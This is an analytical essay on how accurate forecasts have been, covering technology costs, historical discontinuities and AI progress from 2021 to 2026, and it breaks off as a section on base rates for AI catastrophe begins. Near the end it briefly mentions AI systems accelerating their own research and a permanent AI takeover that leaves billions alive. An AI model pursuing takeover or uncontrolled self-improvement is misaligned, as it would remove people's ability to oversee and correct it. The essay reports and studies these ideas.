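Experts know about new factories, laboratory results and coming shortages, none of which appear in a cost series. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether that knowledge helped. They compared experts' forecasts from structured surveys with forecasts from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, which used only the data available at the time. They checked both against costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore and offshore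 wind, and two kinds of electrolyser (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

Each method gave a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research institute whose staff worked on the study. The researchers are right to warn against concluding that models are better in general, because the six technologies came from one sector and the same policies and markets affected most of them. The results therefore provide less evidence than six independent tests would.

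Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that climate policies and new markets had changed the whole sector, pushing costs down faster than before. If so, there was a structural break, and the experts were well placed to foresee it. Their forecasts were still less accurate than those from models that assumed past trends would continue.

A larger survey of wind experts in 2015 had a similar result. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, reports that costs soon fell below even the experts' low-cost scenario, which they had given a 10% chance. In the years after the survey, costs fell two to four times as fast with each doubling as they had over the long run. When researchers repeated the survey five years later, the experts forecast onshore wind costs roughly in line with the long-run trend rather than assuming the recent faster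 decline would last. That was reasonable, given how much Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records.

Battery forecasts missed by more. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), 1,100 expert forecasts taken together put the price of battery packs for electric trucks at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, and the International Energy Agency predicted much the same. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends forecasting with Wright's law instead, which relates cost to total production. Battery costs have fallen 28% with each doubling of total production, and production has grown 60% a year.

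But those two trends can't both continue to 2050. Growth of 60% a year would multiply production about 200,000 times in 26 years and bring the price down to about 30 cents. The paper forecasts a price of $27 in 2050, which is only four doublings of production from $100. At 60% a year, production would reach that level by about 2030, so the forecast makes sense only if growth slows dramatically. Even people who argue for trusting the trend have to decide when part of it will end.

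### Solar power

For years, energy models have mostly underestimated how much solar capacity the world would install and overestimated what it would cost, as Way and colleagues (2022) explain in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows, so a model that underestimates installations will also underestimate how far costs fall.

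Way and colleagues found that the models' projections of the fall in solar costs between 2010 and 2020 averaged 2.6% a year, while the actual fall was about 15% a year. Nagy and colleagues extrapolated the trend in costs up to 2009 to predict that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies a fall of about 10% a year. The comparison below is rough because the sources measure solar costs in different ways.

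| Forecast made around 2010 | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 if it was 100 in 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0% | 100 |
| Average energy model | 2.6% | 77 |
| Continued trend | about 10% | 35 |
| **Actual** | **about 15%** | **20** |

The energy models did better than a forecast of no change, but their adjustment from "no change" should have been about six times as large on a logarithmic scale. Relative to the trend, they adjusted in the wrong direction. They predicted that costs would fall more slowly than the trend, but costs fell faster, which gives a scale factor of about −0.7.

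Forecasts were too pessimistic partly because modellers assumed solar costs could not fall below certain "floors", and actual costs kept falling below them. Social pressure may also have contributed. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being laughed out of the room if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar has already achieved one. He also said that real floors may exist, and that solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, the main raw material, had become so expensive. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many forecasts for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

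Forecasters had a more convincing reason to doubt the trend in the late 2000s, when expensive materials had pushed solar prices up for several years. Industry experts called the rise a brief aberration, and they were right. Nagy and colleagues' forecast returned to the long-run trend line, so it fell well below the latest price. Farmer and Lafond's method would have started from that price, much as an intercept correction does. Forecasts that start from the latest price are generally more accurate, especially over short periods, but here that approach would have carried a temporary rise into the forecast for every later year.

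### How often technologies jump

The opposite claim is that a technology is about to jump ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collected past examples to judge how likely such a jump is in AI. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years.

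Of the 38 trends the group examined, 15 had at least one jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump that was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point lay well outside it. Ten events caused all the robust jumps of this size, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

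The 32% is not a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts asked the public for examples of sudden progress, offered a bounty for them and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says this skews the sample heavily towards large jumps, and the group describes its figures as a loose upper bound. However, some trends covered only short periods, so the group may have missed jumps in them.

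Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, whether each had ever advanced suddenly. He counted 19 that had, 13 that might have and 18 that probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had jumps that seemed big. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which leaves 4 in 50 (8%), or roughly 10% after rounding up.

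A researcher from AI Impacts replied that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are so broad that they were bound to contain a jump. Wikipedia's list also has a selection effect, since inventions that changed things suddenly are more likely to be remembered. The true share could therefore be below 10%. However, Sempere thought AI Impacts' standard was too strict, because it excludes the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

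Sempere estimates that a technology about which nothing else is known has about a 0.1% chance each year of a sudden jump equal to a century of progress at its earlier rate. AI Impacts' average is the same. The agreement is partly luck, because AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to jump, which raised its average, but followed some of them back through thousands of years in which little happened, which lowered it. The chance of such a jump in the next decade is then about 1%. Raising that to 20% because a breakthrough seems near improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 10.5%.

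Measuring jumps in years also makes them much easier to find in slow-moving trends. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of American milk fell about 2% a year, so a century of progress would cut it to roughly a seventh. Transistor costs fell about 39% a year, and a century at that rate would divide them by 5 × 10²¹. A sudden hundredfold improvement would be astonishing in either product, but it would count as a jump of only nine years in transistors.

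### Jumps that trends could have predicted

Some of the largest jumps happened when a second technology, which had been improving for years, became able to do the same job. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how passenger liners set the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a modified bomber made the trip about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. Once their range was long enough, the record reflected more than a decade of improvements in their speed all at once.

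In 1957, intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in the speed at which weapons could cross the Atlantic. Until then, the fastest way was an aeroplane flying at under 300 knots. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across. A forecaster who extended only the trend for aeroplanes would have missed the jump, but one who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that it would come as soon as rockets could fly that far.

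Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee from any trend. Explosives had improved roughly fourfold over a thousand years, and then nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The jump came from a newly discovered source of energy, and the weapons don't work without a critical mass of material. The Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. A physicist who knew about fission in 1940 had an excellent reason to set the historical trend aside. But theory misled physicists about superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. They took the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, until new materials superconducted above 90 kelvin in 1987.

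Whether an invention counts as a jump can depend on what is measured and which trend it is compared with. The 1858 telegraph cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. For a message of 140 characters, it was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend, but a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that lost money for years, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for accelerating growth.

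AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured:

| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of over a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature of a product, such as a building's height | 16 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | 6 | 0 |
| Other, including prices and effects on society | 8 | 1 |

There are few cases, and several of the product features are different ways of measuring the tallest structure. The pattern still makes sense because engineers can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record in AI Impacts' data was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Penicillin did not cause even a ten-year jump in progress against American syphilis deaths.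 A claim that a record is about to be broken by a wide margin is therefore more credible than a claim that costs or death rates are about to drop suddenly.

### Solar panels and nuclear reactors

Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the 1950s. The cost of American nuclear electricity then doubled or tripled, while solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Forecasters were too pessimistic about solar, and in both cases they would have done better to give more weight to the technology's own record.

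That comparison makes experts look worse than they probably are, because solar and nuclear power are two of the most extreme cases in the data. Expecting an unusual trend to become more ordinary is often sensible, even though it looks mistaken in hindsight for the technologies that turned out to be the most unusual.

Some of the difference between solar and nuclear costs was visible in advance. Factories make huge numbers of nearly identical solar panels, so a manufacturer can try an improvement and use it in the next batch within weeks. Builders assemble reactors on site, a few at a time, and often change the design to suit the location or new safety rules. Stricter safety rules also raise the cost per unit of electricity even when the engineering improves. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no lasting trend, so the right baseline for coal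 is no change.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a way to use such differences in forecasts. In 2024, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a new technology's parts are and how much each project has to customise them, rather than to predict its cost. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. By 2024 everyone knew that solar panels had become cheap, which may have influenced both the ratings and the choice of categories. A fairer test would use technologies whose costs nobody knows yet.

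*From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but that it began to fall faster with each doubling of the total launched around 2010, the year SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket. The paper's central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, assuming that the mass sent into orbit keeps growing as it has since 2010. A forecaster who used the whole record since Sputnik would expect a slower fall. The case for relying on recent data is stronger here than it was for the hurricane counts of 2004 and 2005, because engineers can point to the rockets that lowered the cost.

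## Forecasts of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

Farmer and Lafond had decades of prices for many of the technologies they studied. AI forecasters often have only a year or two of scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to compare AI systems, and a single new model can score several times the previous record. It is therefore often unclear what continuing the trend would mean, and whether a forecaster expected more or less progress than that.

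### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had helped to build. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, they expected the record to rise from about 44% to 57.1%, and it reached 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

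The adjustments for MATH and MMLU made the forecasts more accurate than a forecast of no change, but they were much too small. The MATH forecast should have risen 7.5 times as far as it did, and the MMLU forecast 1.8 times as far.

The MATH result depended on a remarkable coincidence. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model whose results appeared on the very day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, and 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. But the longer forecasts were too low as well. The Hypermind crowd predicted a little over 50% for mid-2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question that Barnett (2021) wrote, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*

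Forecasters had little data to extrapolate from in 2021. The MATH paper had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, which suggested that larger models alone would not get far. A reader of Steinhardt's essay proposed looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Early progress on previous benchmarks is a sensible reference class, but one striking example doesn't establish its base rate.

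In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. He had looked at overall trends and listed specific improvements that researchers could still make. He could easily imagine these adding 14 percentage points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that developers would train the next models on more data as well as make them bigger.

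The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt, while the Hypermind crowd was far off on MMLU again. Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems would already give about 74.2%. One participant suspected that uninformed forecasters stayed too close to the current record because Hypermind plotted it beside each question.

### The tournament of 2022

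Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. In the table, QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

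| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

These probabilities depend partly on how finely a question divides the possible outcomes, so 24.6% isn't necessarily a poor result. Comparing the groups is more informative, and the experts did better on all four questions.

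The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts 0.60 million.

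The experts forecast more progress than the superforecasters did on AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts may have known more about AI, but the results would be much the same if specialists simply expected more from new technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both algorithms. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat the trend algorithm.

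Those comparisons cover all the subjects together, so they don't show how well the methods forecast AI in particular. On MATH, for instance, a forecast of "no change" from the July 2022 record of 50.3% missed the 2024 outcome of 94.8% by 44.5 points. The AI experts' median forecast, which was 80% by Steinhardt's account, missed by 14.8 points. But trend extrapolation wasn't an obvious alternative. A straight line through the scores of August 2021 and June 2022 passes 100% in the summer of 2023, when the actual record was about 70%. A line drawn a month earlier, before Minerva, would have been almost flat.

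Some participants were working from outdated results. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They later raised it. Steinhardt says they may have run out of time, and that the experts may have looked better partly because they had heard of Minerva.

The XPT participants also expected the causes of progress to grow more slowly than they had been. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of algorithmic progress and of yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs with estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. Algorithmic progress is how much less computing power developers need each year to get the same result.

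| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

In ten years, spending grows 2.8-fold at 11% a year and almost 19-fold at 34% a year. If growth has been fast, people who forecast slow growth are claiming that things are about to be different, even if they think of themselves as cautious and resistant to claims of novelty. Their claim needs evidence, much as the cost floors in solar forecasts did.

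### Two sets of forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but few had much, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, found the median benchmark forecasts fairly accurate. The starting scores below include o3's, an OpenAI model announced while the survey was open. The last column divides the actual change by the forecast change, so a figure above 1 means that forecasters expected too little change.

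| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual change ÷ forecast change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

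All five forecasts were more accurate than predicting no change. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the adjustments cut the total squared error by about seven-eighths. Their scale factor was 1.35, which means the forecasters needed to adjust a little more. This differs from the planners who raised demand forecasts, who usually needed to adjust less.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI concludes from their written reasons that some ignored the trend and only remarked that the test was hard. Others thought that AI companies would keep quiet about good hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, a plausible argument that made their forecasts worse. Those who forecast too high on SWE-bench Verified argued, correctly, that scores tend to climb quickly once they start climbing and that companies were working hard on that test, but the record stopped at 81%.

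Revenue surprised the respondents more than any benchmark did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The respondents' forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have produced a forecast of $21.8 billion if applied to the newer figure. The outdated starting point therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall, and faster growth for the rest. Many respondents said they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew by about 4.8 times.

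They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The share had been roughly 0.4%, so they were right that it would rise, but a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

The AI Digest respondents mostly expected existing trends to continue. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted an acceleration. In the scenario, AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, and progress explodes during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the group later raised its estimate to about 75% as of July 2026.

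Treated as a scale factor, a pace of 65% is above the break-even point, so the AI 2027 scenario was more accurate than a forecast of "no change". This comparison is rough, and some individual predictions did much worse. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The prediction missed by 10.5 points, while "no change" would have missed by 2.5. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted.

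The 65% also depends on choices that another grader might make differently. The AI Futures Project averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can finish was 104% of the pace in a central version of the group's forecasting model, but 66% of the pace on the graph the group published, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 66% seems the fairer grade.

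### How long a task AI can finish

Those task lengths come from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and records how long human experts need for each. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The measure has no upper limit, so it avoids the problem with benchmarks, where scores cannot exceed 100%.

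In April and May 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked how long this horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest measured before then was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

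The forecasts imply a doubling time, which shows what trend the panel had in mind. The survey opened on 20 April, 8.4 months before the end of the year, so a start of 1.5 hours gives:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 5.5 months | 4.3 hours |
| 4.5 months | 5.5 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours |

Experts and superforecasters were in effect assuming that the horizon would double about every seven months. After looking at the same METR data a few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The panel's forecasts were therefore well below a continuation of the recent trend, whether or not its members realised this.

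The experts seem to have expected a much sharper slowdown after 2026. Their median year for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two answers together imply a doubling time of at least two years. This figure is only a rough guide, because people often answer separate questions inconsistently and the medians may come from different people. The superforecasters' median year was 2028. They had been more pessimistic about AI than the experts in 2022, but on this question they expected faster progress.

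The starting point mattered too. Mythos Preview doubled the record midway through the survey. Someone who started from its 3.1 hours on 8 May and still assumed a seven-month doubling time would have forecast 6.7 hours, slightly more than someone who started from the old record and used the fastest rate in the table.

In an earlier LEAP survey, experts also underestimated progress on a hard programming benchmark. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a top score of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of only 15 problems, and that four earlier models had already solved three different problems between them. The jump was therefore smaller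 than it looks, but GPT-5.2 still reached the median expert's 2030 forecast about five years early.

### Unsolved mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics. Between June and the autumn of 2025, LEAP experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was 60%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A quarter of them said 81% or more, and a quarter said 30% or less.

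On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This resolved the LEAP question 14 years before its deadline.

The Brier score doesn't reflect how early the event happened, so a forecast of 60% looks fine with a score of 0.16. If the median expert had thought a solution equally likely in every year until 2040, 60% overall would have meant about a 7% chance in the first 15 months. The same calculation gives about 13% for the more optimistic quarter of experts and 3% for the sceptical quarter. Most of them probably thought later years were likelier, so their actual estimates for 2026 would have been even lower.

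Other forecasters did no better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a similar question, with a median date of about 2054. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

A base rate wouldn't have helped much. In 25 years, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The useful evidence was the trend in AI's performance on easier mathematics. Todd followed that trend, but doubted that skill at hard problems with known answers would carry over to finding new ideas. His doubt was reasonable because the two kinds of work differ, and he had no earlier case to show how large the gap would be.

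### Which trend to continue

In his essay, Todd scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "in six months" as six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

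AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record for company leaders. Of the five prominent public predictions that the site had settled by August 2026, four were misses. These included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The records differ partly because the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The site also seeks out the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd's standard is probably good enough for planning the next decade, but it is too lenient for an investor whose money is due back next year.

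Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or revert to the old one. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. This was less of a mistake than it seems, because if both trends are equally likely to continue, a halfway forecast has half the expected squared error of a forecast that follows either one, even though it is sure to miss. Economists who add half of the latest error to the next forecast use the same reasoning. The halfway forecast became harder to defend as more results followed the faster trend, and Todd says he had corrected for this by the end of 2025.

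His other error was thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. He now says a rise from 2% to 4% should count as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. This works for low scores, but a score of 60% can't double. Odds avoid the problem because they can keep growing as a score approaches 100%.

FrontierMath scores show how much the choice of scale matters. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024, just before o3, to 40.7% at the end of 2025. In odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved), that is a rise from about 0.02 to 0.69, or about 34 times. The same growth in odds in 2026 would have taken the score to 96%, and it reached 94% by September. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

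But the calculation looks this good partly because it starts just before o3. With a start just after o3, at 24%, the odds grow only by a factor of 2.2 in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 gives 60%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 had no firm rule for deciding whether o3's jump belonged to the trend.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra made ten forecasts about tasks that AI might master that year, and in August she scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead, and practical organisation was roughly on schedule. AI systems had earned perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad, but she knew of no AI that had planned a wedding from start to finish, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She notes that tasks easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI,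 so her list probably overstates how far ahead of schedule AI is in general. Partly for this reason, she does not automatically raise her estimates for more extreme events, such as AI replacing all the researchers at an AI company.

### Signs of a further acceleration

In November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period was already part of the faster trend that Todd had hesitated to extrapolate, so forecasters now had a third, even faster trend to consider.

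Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, even though overall progress had been slower than in the scenario. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

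The group's members moved their forecasts later during 2025, as progress fell behind the scenario. In April 2026 they moved them earlier by more than a year, because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved them slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also warned that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for predicting when AI would automate coding, since nobody knows how long a horizon such automation requires. Forecasters should revise in both directions as evidence arrives, but swings this large suggest that each forecast depended heavily on the latest few months of data.

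If the 80% time horizon is 6 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach 48 hours by the end of 2027 if it doubled every four months, or 384 hours if it doubled every two. A forecaster who can't decide between the two trends might choose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 136 hours, and would be wrong by a factor of 2.8 whichever trend held.

The case for expecting acceleration is better than it was in 2025, when it rested only on a steeper line through recent scores. METR has since found a cause, AI's help with research, and tried to estimate its effect. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari want hydrologists to have this kind of evidence before they stop assuming a constant flood rate, but the effect of a new dam is much easier to calculate than the effect of AI's help with research. METR's estimate covers one company and has a wide range, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic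 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### One surprise or several

The forecasters differed in what they expected relative to the trend at the time:

| Forecasters | Expected relative to the recent trend | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XPT participants, 2022 | Slowdown in spending and algorithmic progress | Benchmarks rose faster than most expected |
| LEAP panel on time horizons, 2026 | Slowdown, with doubling every 7 months instead of about 4 | METR measured nearly the year-end figure within weeks |
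| Todd, early 2025 | Halfway between an older, slower trend and the recent one | Mostly too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, for 2025 | Continuation | Benchmarks close, revenue nearly twice the forecast |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Acceleration | About 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace |

The groups that expected AI capabilities to slow down did worst. Forecasts that extended the existing trend did well on benchmarks for 2025. Forecasts of an acceleration were premature that year but looked better by late 2026.

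The dozens of forecasts that were too low are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same few models set the records on most of these tests. For example, o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, so anyone who failed to foresee that one model was wrong about both. Revenue also depends on these models, though less directly.

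If n forecast errors all have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent errors. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones.

Multiplying the XPT probabilities in the table of four AI outcomes favours the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, but this treats the outcomes as independent. If the four were a single surprise, the experts' advantage would be closer to 3 to 1. Someone who began with 3-to-1 confidence in the superforecasters would then be undecided.

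The misses were spread over five years and had different causes. Minerva came out more than two years before o3, and the mathematical results of 2026 came more than a year after o3. Most forecasters therefore expected too little on perhaps three or four separate occasions, which is still a fair amount of evidence that they tend to be too cautious about AI capabilities.

The forecasting record isn't enough to justify correcting every forecast by a fixed rule. The forecasts that were too high were for resistance to altered images, public worry about technology, and scores on SWE-bench Verified. Doubling every predicted rise in the AI Digest survey would have improved the forecast for Cybench, but it would have produced a forecast of 104% for SWE-bench Verified.

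## Base rates proposed for AI catastrophe

AI has never killed a large share of humanity, so any base rate for such a catastrophe has to come from other events. The choice of events can move the estimate for 2100 from 0.025% to 51%. Nobody can yet check these forecasts against outcomes, whereas people who forecast benchmark scores usually learn within a few years how far off they were.

Forecasters also define catastrophe differently. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people might survive. A question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive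 would fit the survey's question and probably Ord's definition, but neither of the XPT's.

### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

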